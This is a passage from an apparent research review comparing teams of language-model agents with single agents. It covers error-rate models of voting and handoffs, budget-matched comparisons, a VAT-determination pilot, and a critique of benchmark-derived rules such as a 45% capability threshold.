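Suppose that p is 0.95, the team has three agents, and r is 0.98. On a 20-step task, the single agent succeeds 36% of the time and the team 67%. On a 100-step task, the rates are 0.6% and 13%. The team's relative advantage grows with depth, from less than twofold to about twentyfold in this example, although both systems usually fail on the 100-step task. Greater width also helps the team, but only up to a limit that depends on N, r and L. The team gains these advantages only if it is better than the single agent at a single step. If r were 0.94, the team would succeed less often than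 the single agent at every depth.

Tang and colleagues also ran debates among copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on mathematics and creative writing. The team's relative gain increased with depth and width, and more with depth, as their theory predicts. However, they did not match the budgets, and their formula also gives the team N attempts at each step without accounting for the extra computation. The agents all attempt the same thing instead of dividing the work, so the result concerns the benefit of redundancy and provides little evidence about breaking up a goal.

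*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combines redundancy with decomposition. Its task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone could usually handle five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed beyond that.

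Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a new agent. The agent receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. The system samples several agents for each move until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It also throws away any response longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong when it produced one. MAKER made all the moves without an error using GPT-4.1 mini.

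To see why voting matters so much, let p be the probability that one agent gets a move right, and suppose the correct answer competes with a single wrong one. If the winner needs a lead of v votes, the probability of completing L moves is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ]⁻ᴸ

With one error per 1,000 moves and no voting (v = 1), the chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of L, so the total computation grows in proportion to L ln L. If each agent instead made m moves before a vote, the computation would grow exponentially with m, since the voters would have to agree on whole sequences of moves.

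Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion using methods from the theory of error-correcting codes. In their model, splitting a task into small parts and cross-checking them can keep the error rate close to zero even over many steps. The model covers only missing results, not confident wrong answers. They regard MAKER as an example of the same structure.

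MAKER demonstrates reliable execution more than planning. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated following a plan from inventing one. They put the strategy in every prompt, and the puzzle, which a short conventional program could also solve, comes already divided into moves. They leave open how a system could divide a task this finely on its own. For most goals an orchestrator receives, nobody knows the right sequence of steps in advance.

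*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) derives bounds on how many agents certain problems need, how much those agents must communicate, and how much faster they can finish. It identifies cases where communication provably helps and others where too few agents or too little communication limits the team.

### Two costs that explain the disagreement

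Anchan and Sen (2026) argue in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that much of the disagreement about whether splitting a task helps comes from ignoring one of two problems. On a long task, a single agent's error rate rises as its context grows (context degradation). A team can avoid much of this by giving each agent a fresh context, but it loses information each time one agent summarises its work for the next (handoff loss).

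The proofs in favour of a single agent leave out context degradation. Tang and colleagues leave out both context degradation and the information lost when one agent passes work to another. MAKER nearly avoids both problems because its agents have very short contexts and pass on the complete position of the disks.

Tran and Kiela had already seen part of this pattern when they damaged the context of a Qwen model. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in a long run, the single agent stayed ahead. Their tests show that a sequential team can overtake a single agent, but not at what task length this would happen.

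Anchan and Sen's model answers that question with a few quantities. The task has L steps, its description takes up c₀ tokens, and each step adds k tokens to the context. If a step fails with probability ε(c) when the context has c tokens, its log-loss is

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

Using log-loss means that the costs of successive steps can be added. The total for a single agent is

G₁ = g(c₀ + k) + g(c₀ + 2k) + … + g(c₀ + Lk)

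Now suppose that each agent in a team does m steps and then writes a summary of s tokens for the next. Let A be the log-loss of the first agent, which starts from the task description alone, and B that of each later agent, which also has the summary in its context:

A = g(c₀ + k) + … + g(c₀ + mk)

B = g(c₀ + s + k) + … + g(c₀ + s + mk)

If m divides L evenly, the team's total is

G_team = A + (L/m − 1)(B + h)

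where h is the handoff loss. Either system succeeds with probability e^(−G), so the one with the smaller total is better.

These formulas assume that steps fail independently once the context length and thinking budget are fixed, and that a single failure ruins the task. They also assume that a longer context never lowers the error rate, that every handoff carries the same nonnegative penalty, and that both systems get the same thinking budget per step. The full model also includes a penalty for writing the team's summaries, which the example below sets to zero.

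### A worked example

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The handoff loss is 0.02, and the log-loss of a step is

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

They chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

At the first transaction, the context has 1,400 tokens and the log-loss is 0.009, which means a failure rate of about 0.9%. By the 20th, the context has grown to 9,000 tokens and the log-loss to 0.047. The single agent's total log-loss over the 20 transactions is 0.56, so it succeeds with probability e^(−0.56), or 57%.

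Four agents could instead handle five transactions each. The first has a log-loss of 0.065. Each of the other three has a higher log-loss, 0.0725, because its context also contains a summary, and each handoff adds 0.02. The total is 0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425, which gives a success rate of 71%.

The same calculation at other lengths gives these success rates:

| Transactions | One agent | Five-step agents | Single-step agents |
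|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

With five transactions, a team of five-step agents is a single agent, so the first two columns agree. Handing off after every transaction does worse, because the context is still so short that there is little degradation to avoid. With 100 transactions, the single agent almost never succeeds, and five-step agents do about three times as well as single-step ones because they hand off less often.

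When log-loss rises in a straight line with context, with slope λ, a team of single-step agents wins if

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

For the ledger, the right-hand side is 21.5, so single-step agents do better from 22 transactions onwards. Raising the handoff loss to 0.05 would move that threshold to 52. Five-step agents already do better at eight transactions. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/(λk)), which is about 4.5 here. Lower handoff losses and faster degradation therefore favour more, smaller subtasks.

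The crossover doesn't always exist. If the error rate stays the same as the context grows, handoffs bring no benefit and the single agent is at least as good at every depth. If the error rate rises and then levels off, a team eventually does better only if the total degradation a fresh agent avoids over its run exceeds the loss from one handoff.

The formulas also imply that MAKER's task requires very low handoff loss. With a loss of 0.02 per handoff, a chain of a million single-step agents would succeed with probability at most about e^(−20,000), however well the agents voted. The loss at each handoff has to be around one in a million or less. Passing on the exact position of every disk makes that possible, but a prose summary of a research project would lose far more.

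In this model, a single agent can get the benefit of a fresh context without delegating. If it writes itself a summary, clears its context and continues, it has the same log-loss as a team. Anchan and Sen make this point about tasks with many independent branches, where one agent could reset its context after each branch. The BrowseComp results for Kimi K2.5 are also consistent with this, since the single agent closed most of the gap with the swarm by discarding its accumulated history. The theory therefore supports managing context, whether through delegation or other means.

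### Testing the prediction

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by ID number, so an agent had to get the earlier amount from its context or a handoff note. Each agent in the team handled five transactions.

Anchan and Sen estimated context degradation from the single-agent runs. The failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure handoff loss, they used 100 separate ledgers. After 12 transactions, they ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a new agent that had only a note. The new agents made fewer errors because their contexts were shorter. After adjusting for context length, they estimated the handoff loss at 0.036.

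From these measurements, the model predicts that the team should start to outperform the other system at a depth of 10. Both systems processed 100 ledgers at each of three depths. The table shows the percentage completed correctly. It excludes fee calculations because each fee depends on the running balance, so one early mistake makes every later fee wrong.

| Depth | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
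|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The team won at every depth, and all the predictions were within 9 percentage points of the results. It also won when only the final balance had to be correct, by 64% to 49% at depth 20 and 10% to 0% at depth 100.

The team's results are the real test of the model. The predictions for the single agent are weaker evidence because they rely on a degradation curve derived from the same runs they were meant to predict. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs had finished.

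All three depths tested in the experiment lie beyond the predicted crossover, so nobody has checked whether the single agent wins on ledgers with fewer than 10 transactions. The crossover estimate is also imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, and the range for the handoff loss includes zero.

The team and the single agent had close but not identical budgets. Each step had the same token limit, but the team also wrote handoff notes beyond that limit, so at depth 20 it generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent. At depth 100 they generated nearly the same number, but the single agent read about ten times as much text as the team because it reread its growing context at every step.

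One small model on one task can't establish where the crossover lies for other models and tasks. An earlier pilot by Anchan and Sen with the same model suggests that the crossover could also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. When they placed up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems, the rate of wrong answers hardly changed, from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the share of responses that didn't present the answer in the required format rose from zero to 25.5%. These results give no reason to split the task for this model if only the arithmetic matters, but splitting a long task could help if another program has to read the answer.

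### Why voting helps less when agents share a model

The ledger teams made one attempt at each step, while Tang and colleagues' team and MAKER also rely on repeated attempts. Repeated attempts help most when the agents make different mistakes. Agents built on the same base model share the same training, so an ambiguous instruction or a gap in the model's knowledge can lead them all to the same mistake, which then wins the vote.

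Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a simple model of shared errors. Each attempt fails with probability ε. With probability ρ, all the attempts have the same outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise they are independent. Adding voters removes the independent errors but not the shared ones, so the failure rate of a majority vote approaches ρε instead of zero.

Suppose each attempt fails 5.5% of the time and ρ is 0.12. Five independent voters would reach a wrong majority only about 0.15% of the time, and adding voters would push that towards zero. With shared errors, the failure rate cannot fall below 0.66%. That may be acceptable for a single question, but over 100 steps it limits the success rate to about 52%, however many agents vote. The real limit is uncertain because the correlation between two agents doesn't determine how often most of a large group fails together. For these figures,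 Anchan and Sen calculate that it could be anywhere from zero to 3.1%.

MAKER succeeded partly because shared errors were rare on its task. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Over the full puzzle, however, some moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the system kept overlong and badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those responses helped more by reducing these double errors than by lowering the average error rate.

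Shared errors also affect whether voting is a good use of a fixed token budget, since one agent could use the same tokens to think for longer. Some errors remain however long the agent thinks. In Anchan and Sen's model, a large enough vote beats longer thinking if the voters' shared errors are rarer than these remaining errors, and loses if they are more common. For a transaction with the figures above, a large enough vote is sure to win if more than 3.1% of answers would still be wrong after unlimited thinking.

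## How can an effect be traced to delegation rather than to extra computing?

An experiment can show that a team beats a single agent without showing that delegation is the reason. Teams usually use more tokens and often have different instructions and tools. Many tests also consist of questions that an agent can answer without taking any action.

### Differences that come with a team

Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 model calls, while a single agent that answers once makes one. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) distinguishes three ways to use the additional calls. A system can take more samples, which means generating several separate answers and choosing among them by a fixed rule such as a majority vote. It can do more thinking, which means continuing one line of work based only on that line's earlier output. Or it can use more agents, which is the only option that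 involves communication, because at least one call receives output from another line of work.

Separating the effect of delegation from that of extra computing can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed 14 comparisons from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, in which five agents answered a question and then debated it. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote over the agents' first answers 74.7%, and the debate 71.5%. The debate's gain over a single answer came from sampling several answers, which added almost eight points, while the debate itself lowered accuracy by about three.

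The same audit covers nine published studies. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but lost its lead in 53 of them once the baseline could also sample several answers. Only 15 of those 53 leads were clearly larger than chance initially. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, and many of the comparisons involve debate, which doesn't divide the task, so the proportion is weak evidence about delegation in general.

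Differences in prompts and tools cause a similar problem, which Kim and colleagues avoided by giving every system the same ones. But identical prompts may suit one design better than another, and the researchers note that tuning the prompts to each design might have changed their results.

The type of test also matters. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Kim and colleagues note that scores rise with team size and reach 89% with five agents, because a vote can cancel out individual errors. When agents act on an environment, an early error can instead spread through everything that follows. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict their experiments to tasks that meet this condition:

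(R_act − R_once) / R_act > δ

R_act is the best expected score for a system that acts and reads the results, R_once is the best expected score for a system that answers in one go, and δ is a threshold that depends on the task. If the best scores are 60% with acting and 15% with a single answer, the left-hand side is 0.75. A task can stop qualifying as models learn to solve it in one go.

### What a fair comparison needs

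Researchers usually control for extra computing by matching budgets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six parts of a budget: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, separate samples, and calls to tools and verifiers. No experiment can equalise all of them, so researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits a team with a gain only if it outperforms a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resources. A baseline that used no more than the team and did at least as well is enough to rule out a gain. Any other outcome leaves the question open.

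Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that communication improved accuracy. The debate's 15 model calls used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers because the agents also read each other's messages.

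The experiment also included a placebo, in which each debater received messages about a different question, cut or repeated to the right length. Accuracy with the placebo was 55.0%, less than two points below the real debate. Most of the debate's score therefore did not depend on what the agents told each other.

Experimenters can easily undercount the tokens that messages use. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as about 2m tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If five agents in a chain use 2,000 tokens each and pass on four messages of 300 tokens each, the total is 10,000 + 2,400 = 12,400 tokens. Experimenters should compare the chain with the best single agent available on the same 12,400-token budget.

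The number of tokens a system actually uses can be hard to verify. Tran and Kiela found the counts reported by model providers unreliable, so they requested the same token budget for the single agent and the team instead. The sequential team wrote about 569 visible words per question and the single agent about 275 when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a requested budget of 10,000 thinking tokens.

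Systems described as matched can still use different amounts of computing. Kim and colleagues say in one place that their systems are matched on total iterations and in another that they are matched on reasoning tokens. Yet their settings allow a single agent up to 10 iterations and the three subagents of a centralised team up to 45 in total. The centralised team also succeeded at nearly the same rate as the single agent but had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens.

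Finally, a fair comparison needs enough tasks and several runs of each. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per system on two of their six benchmarks, so a typical score was uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way. Repeating a run shows how much an agent's results vary on the same task, but it cannot replace a wider selection of tasks.

### Measures of coordination and how they can mislead

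Kim and colleagues also measure what happens during a run. In the formulas below, T is the number of turns (exchanges in which an agent reasons and responds), S is the success rate and E = 1 − S is the error rate. The examples use Kim and colleagues' averages over six benchmarks.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination overhead | (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100% | Centralised team, 27.7 turns against 7.2: 285% |
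| Efficiency | S_team / (T_team / T_single) | Centralised team: 0.120, against 0.466 for a single agent |
| Task-level error amplification | E_team / E_single | Independent team, 63.0% errors against 53.4%: 1.18 |
| Trace-level error amplification | Estimated from the tokens in the record of a run | Independent team: 17.2 |

Coordination overhead is measured in turns rather than tokens or time, so an overhead of 285% doesn't mean that the user pays or waits nearly four times as much.

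Efficiency falls whenever the number of turns rises faster than the success rate. If a single agent solves 40% of its tasks and a team solves 80% but takes four times as many turns, the team's efficiency is 0.20, half the single agent's 0.40. Someone who needs the tasks done may still prefer the team, because it solves twice as many.

Task-level error amplification depends heavily on the baseline error rate. An increase from 2% to 4% gives a factor of 2, while an increase from 50% to 52% gives a factor of 1.04, although both add two percentage points.

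Trace-level error amplification, which Kim and colleagues describe as the extra work that arises from coordination failures between agents, is the easiest measure to misread. Independent teams had a value of 17.2, but their task-level factor was only 1.18, so they did not give 17 times as many wrong answers. Each kind of team also has one fixed value for all six benchmarks, so the measure cannot show how coordination changes from task to task. In a regression that included Kim and colleagues' other measures, it had no statistically significant effect on performance.

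### A worked example: calculating VAT

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, combined several of these controls in a small pilot on working out value-added tax (VAT) for invoices, many of them between European countries. Each case requires five decisions: the category of the goods or services, the country whose rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and finally who owes the tax. Under a "reverse charge", the business customer accounts for the tax instead of the supplier. A conventional program with a simplified set of tax rules supplies the right answer to every decision, so Santos could see where an error began.

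All the systems ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive model, with the same tools, output formats and checks. The plain single agent made all five decisions without an orchestrator, and if its output failed the checks, it could redo the whole case up to three times. In the control, one worker also made all five decisions, but an orchestrator assigned the work, checked the records and sent back anything that failed. Comparing these two shows the effect of orchestration without division of labour. Three other systems split the same decisions among two, three and five workers.

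The pilot's orchestrator is an ordinary program that makes no model calls, and Santos decided in advance how to divide the work. The pilot therefore tests the effect of dividing work, not how well an agent can decompose a goal.

Each system handled 40 cases five times.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single agent | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| Orchestrator, one worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
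| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

The one-worker control scored 3.5 points below the plain agent, a difference that could be chance, so orchestration alone brought no visible benefit. Two workers scored 11 points above one worker, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 21 points. But none of the four main comparisons was statistically significant after Santos corrected for multiple comparisons. Santos had decided beforehand that a middle division would count as best only if it clearly beat both the coarsest and the finest. The two-worker team's 6-point lead over five workers narrowly missed that standard.

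The errors suggest why dividing the task between two workers might work. In 30 of the plain agent's 49 wrong runs, the first error was in choosing the country. With five workers, the first error in 39 of 46 wrong runs came at the final decision, where one worker had to reconcile records written by the others. The two-worker team's only handoff came between these two steps.

The team of two used 23% more tokens than the plain agent, so Santos tried to match the budgets by giving the plain agent a longer role description, worked examples and an instruction to make notes. Its accuracy rose by only one point, to 76.5%, which left it 6.5 points behind the team. The confidence interval for this gap runs from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 points ahead. Under the criterion Santos had set in advance, extra tokens therefore remain a possible explanation of the team's advantage, although the plain agent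 gained little from them.

The test has two other weaknesses. The enlarged single agent still used 9% fewer tokens than the team, so even a clear gap would not have counted as a gain for the team under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule. The single agent also used its extra tokens on a longer prompt, when further attempts might have helped more.

Another part of the pilot supports that suspicion. Santos forced some calls to time out to see how well each system recovered. With one orchestrated worker, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 88.0%, higher than any team achieved in the pilot. The worker used about 2.9 times its normal number of tokens, and Santos attributes the improvement to roughly two extra attempts at the whole case, filtered by the checks. This test was unplanned, and no team had the same budget, but it shows how much one worker might gain from extra computing without dividing the work.

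Forty cases are too few to confirm effects of this size, which Santos estimates would take about 90. The pilot covers one model and one way of grouping the decisions. The program that supplied the answers also generated the cases, which therefore lack the ambiguous descriptions and bad data of real invoices. Santos repaired three faults in the test software and reran the affected parts. One fault had made the matched-budget runs use the plain agent's original prompt, which would have made that test meaningless.

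### What final scores leave out

A success rate doesn't show how much help a system had. Two systems can both complete 80% of their tasks even if a person repeatedly corrected one but never the other. Zhu and Cai recommend running repeated trials and reporting how often people intervened and how severe the failures were. Repeated trials matter because an agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

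A test score also reveals little about recovery if nothing changes during the test. Zhu and Cai propose long tasks that include interruptions, expired credentials, new policies and jobs that the agent should cancel rather than finish.

They also want researchers to count the tasks a system completed separately from those that an outside check confirmed. In the VAT pilot, all 200 ordinary runs of the plain agent passed the built-in checks, but 49 were wrong. The checks covered things such as format, citations and consistency, so a wrong answer can pass them.

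Santos then replaced one record in every case with a wrong one that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. About nine in ten orchestrated runs still ended with a result that passed the checks. Accuracy fell to 40.5% with one worker, 34.5% with two or three, and 31.0% with five. The orchestrated systems later replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but the replacement could also be wrong, and other workers had often already used the false record. The plain agent's accuracy was still 56.0%, but its test was easier because Santos inserted the error after the agent had finished the other decisions. Without the answer key, most of the wrong results would have looked like finished, validated tax decisions.

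## On which tasks do teams of agents beat a single agent?

Teams of agents have done much better than single agents on questions that split into separate lines of research, and much worse on short tasks whose steps depend on each other. The widest set of measurements comes from Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, who released their first results in December 2025 and later added two benchmarks. Their revised study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and system design.

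### Results on six kinds of task

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each worked as a single agent and in independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. Results on the two newest benchmarks cover only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn one. Every system had the same prompts and tools, but the teams probably used more tokens.

The table gives average success rates, in percent, for the single agent and two of the four kinds of team.

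| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Office work | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Software repair | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

Kim and colleagues report most of their results as relative changes, which look larger than the percentage-point differences in the table. The centralised team gained 80.8% on financial analysis, or 28 percentage points. The decentralised team did best on web research, but its 9.2% gain was only three points. Decentralised teams also gained 5.6% on office work. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on software repair, by between 2% and 15%. Losses on crafting ranged from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent ones.

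The relative change averaged −0.3% across all six benchmarks and four kinds of team. This average is of little use in choosing a system because it combines large gains on one benchmark with large losses on another.

### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The financial questions resemble the work of a junior analyst and typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. In one run that Kim and colleagues describe, a single agent searched the web for merger news and found only surface-level results. It then skimmed company filings and spent its remaining turns on one search after another. A centralised team assigned news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and the effects on the company's operations to a third. None of them needed the others' findings to start, and the orchestrator combined their reports.

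The crafting tasks are much shorter. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. But the lookup takes one call, and every agent can already see the inventory. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the team used part of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

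These two runs help explain the averages, but they don't show how much of the gain on financial analysis came from dividing the work. Independent teams gained about 20 of the 28 points without an orchestrator, using an aggregator that only joined the agents' outputs together. The benchmark uses expert-written rubrics for scoring, so a longer answer that combines several agents' findings may meet more of the criteria. The orchestrator itself may have added closer to the remaining eight points, and some of those could come from extra computing.

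The crafting losses also depend on how the teams are designed. Li and colleagues' system, AutoSwarm, beat a single agent on problems from the same benchmark, but lost almost all of its lead without the review step. A team can apparently do well on a sequential task if it uses its extra agents to check the work.

Kim and colleagues scored the complexity of each benchmark from 0 to 1 and proposed that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. Their own results don't fit this threshold. Teams gained the most on financial analysis (0.407) and lost the most on crafting (0.419), though both score just above the threshold. Teams also did worse than single agents on software repair, which scores only 0.255. The score also takes into account how badly teams did on each benchmark, so it can't independently predict their performance. Kim and colleagues conclude that what matters is how much each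 step depends on the one before, and the examples support this better than they support the threshold.

### How much teams multiply errors

This study's often-quoted error amplification figures, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, are trace-level estimates, not ratios of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of task-level error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3.

That range does not show the large differences between tasks. On crafting, the centralised team failed 71.8% of the time and the single agent 43.2%, so the team's error rate was 1.66 times as high. On financial analysis, the team failed 36.9% of the time and the single agent 65.1%, a ratio of 0.57. For independent teams, the ratio was about 0.69 on financial analysis and 1.92 on crafting. The same topology can therefore reduce errors on one task and nearly double them on another, so no single amplification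 factor describes it.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also propose the rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They reason that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains.

The threshold comes from a regression, a statistical model that relates each system's success rate to such things as the underlying model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Let z be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above its average. In the regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

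0.040 − 0.236z

This is zero at z = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

It is very uncertain where the threshold lies. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The evidence for a threshold is also weaker than it first appears. The coefficient of −0.236 is statistically significant if the 260 configurations are treated as independent (p = 0.004). But configurations on the same benchmark tend to have similar results, and there are only six benchmarks. Correcting for this makes the coefficient non-significant (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues still call the capability limit their most robust finding, because a different coefficient remains significant after the correction.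 However, that coefficient shows only that systems do better on tasks where single agents also do well, not that adding agents becomes less useful.

The averages for the six benchmarks fit the rule only loosely. On office work, the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, but decentralised teams still did slightly better. The centralised team did worse than the single agent on command-line work, even though the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time.

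Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, and it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of them. But each combination had only 20 tasks, and chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a single agent and a team would both solve 45% of tasks in the long run, and the team solves 9 of these 20. The team seems to gain 10 points on a weak baseline if the single agent happens to solve 7, and to lose 10 points on a strong one if it happens to solve 11.

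Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, derive the size of this effect. Let β be the true slope of the team's gain against the single agent's ability, and λ the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences in ability. If the two systems' random errors are independent, the measured slope approaches

λβ − (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.8, the measured slope is −0.2 even when ability has no effect (β = 0). But chance doesn't fully explain getting 15 out of 16 right. In Yang and Shi's simulations of a similar check, that happened 4% of the time when ability had a substantial effect and 1% when it had none, so the result slightly favours the rule.

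### A new test of the rule

Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with an AI model playing the customer. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the company's database, and an adviser on company policy. Of the 16 combinations of model and company they ran as planned, 13 passed their basic technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of those 13 and about as well in the other.

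The rule predicts a gain when a single agent's success rate is below 45%. Only two combinations were clearly below that, both involving the telecoms company. Success fell in both, from 32.7% to 19.3% with GPT-5 nano and from 34.0% to 12.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The team was limited to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a typical long conversation, and it often reached that limit. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. In one combination near the threshold, replacing the model that played the customer turned the tie into a 10-point gain for the team, so the choice of simulated customer can matter as much as the design of the system.

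This team also had an avoidable handicap, because its orchestrator decided what to change in the database without seeing the definitions of the database tools. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written, and some orders named tools that didn't exist. Yang and Shi found a fix that raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but they did not rerun the experiment with it. The results are good evidence that a weak single agent doesn't guarantee a gain from delegation, but weaker evidence of how a better-designed team would do.

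### Predicting the best design

Kim and colleagues report that the regression also picks the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing. In their January 2026 summary of the earlier version, they describe this as 87% of "unseen tasks", which could mislead readers because the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. The regression had already used results from other models on the same kind of task.

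The regression predicts actual success rates much less well. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination and their interactions add very little.

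Another proposed rule, that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, is based on one of those interactions. That interaction is not statistically significant after correcting for the small number of benchmarks (p = 0.205). The averages don't clearly support the rule either. Centralised teams did about 1% worse than a single agent on office work, which has 16 tools, and 19% worse on command-line work, which has two.

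Kim and colleagues tested the regression on the web research tasks with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that a hybrid team would do best with each model, scoring 56%. But the hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team beat them with every model. The best team beat the single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each Gemini model.

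Most of the models in the main study are more than a year old, and a better model can change both the single agent's success rate and how well a team coordinates. The contrast between financial analysis and crafting is large enough to take seriously, but the 45% threshold and the 87% accuracy need retesting on newer models before anyone uses them to choose a design.

### Automatically designed teams

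In Kim and colleagues' study, people chose the topologies. Some frameworks instead use AI to design the team, aiming to fit it to the task. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six such frameworks with a majority vote over five answers from one model.

The table shows their results with GPT-5. The final row is a set of stock-trading problems they wrote for the study. "Best framework" means whichever of the six scored highest on that row's test. This favours the frameworks, since nobody would know in advance which one would score highest.

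| Test | Vote over five answers | Cost | Best framework | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 87.4% | $46 | 87.0% | $39 |
| Hard mathematics | 33.9% | $116 | 38.2% | $1,288 |
| Software repair | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% | $227 |
| Web research | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% | $126 |
| Stock-trading problems | 57.0% | $478 | 63.0% | $910 |

Voting matched or beat every framework on three of the five tests. Many frameworks did far worse than the best one. MAS-Zero, for example, cost $9,239 on the stock-trading problems and scored 33.8%, well below voting.

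Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that automatically designed teams consistently underperform voting, but hard mathematics is an exception. With GPT-5, the MAS-Orchestra framework scored 37.6% on these problems for $147, only about a quarter more than voting cost. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the MaAS framework scored 34.5% and voting scored 26.2%, at almost the same cost. The Gemini comparison needs repeating because it comes from a single run on 168 problems, but high spending alone doesn't explain these gains.

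The web research results are also hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' results. A single GPT-5 answer scored 83% in Jwalapuram and colleagues' test, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 45% as a single agent in Kim and colleagues' test. Jwalapuram and colleagues probably used a much easier version, which may have needed less searching.

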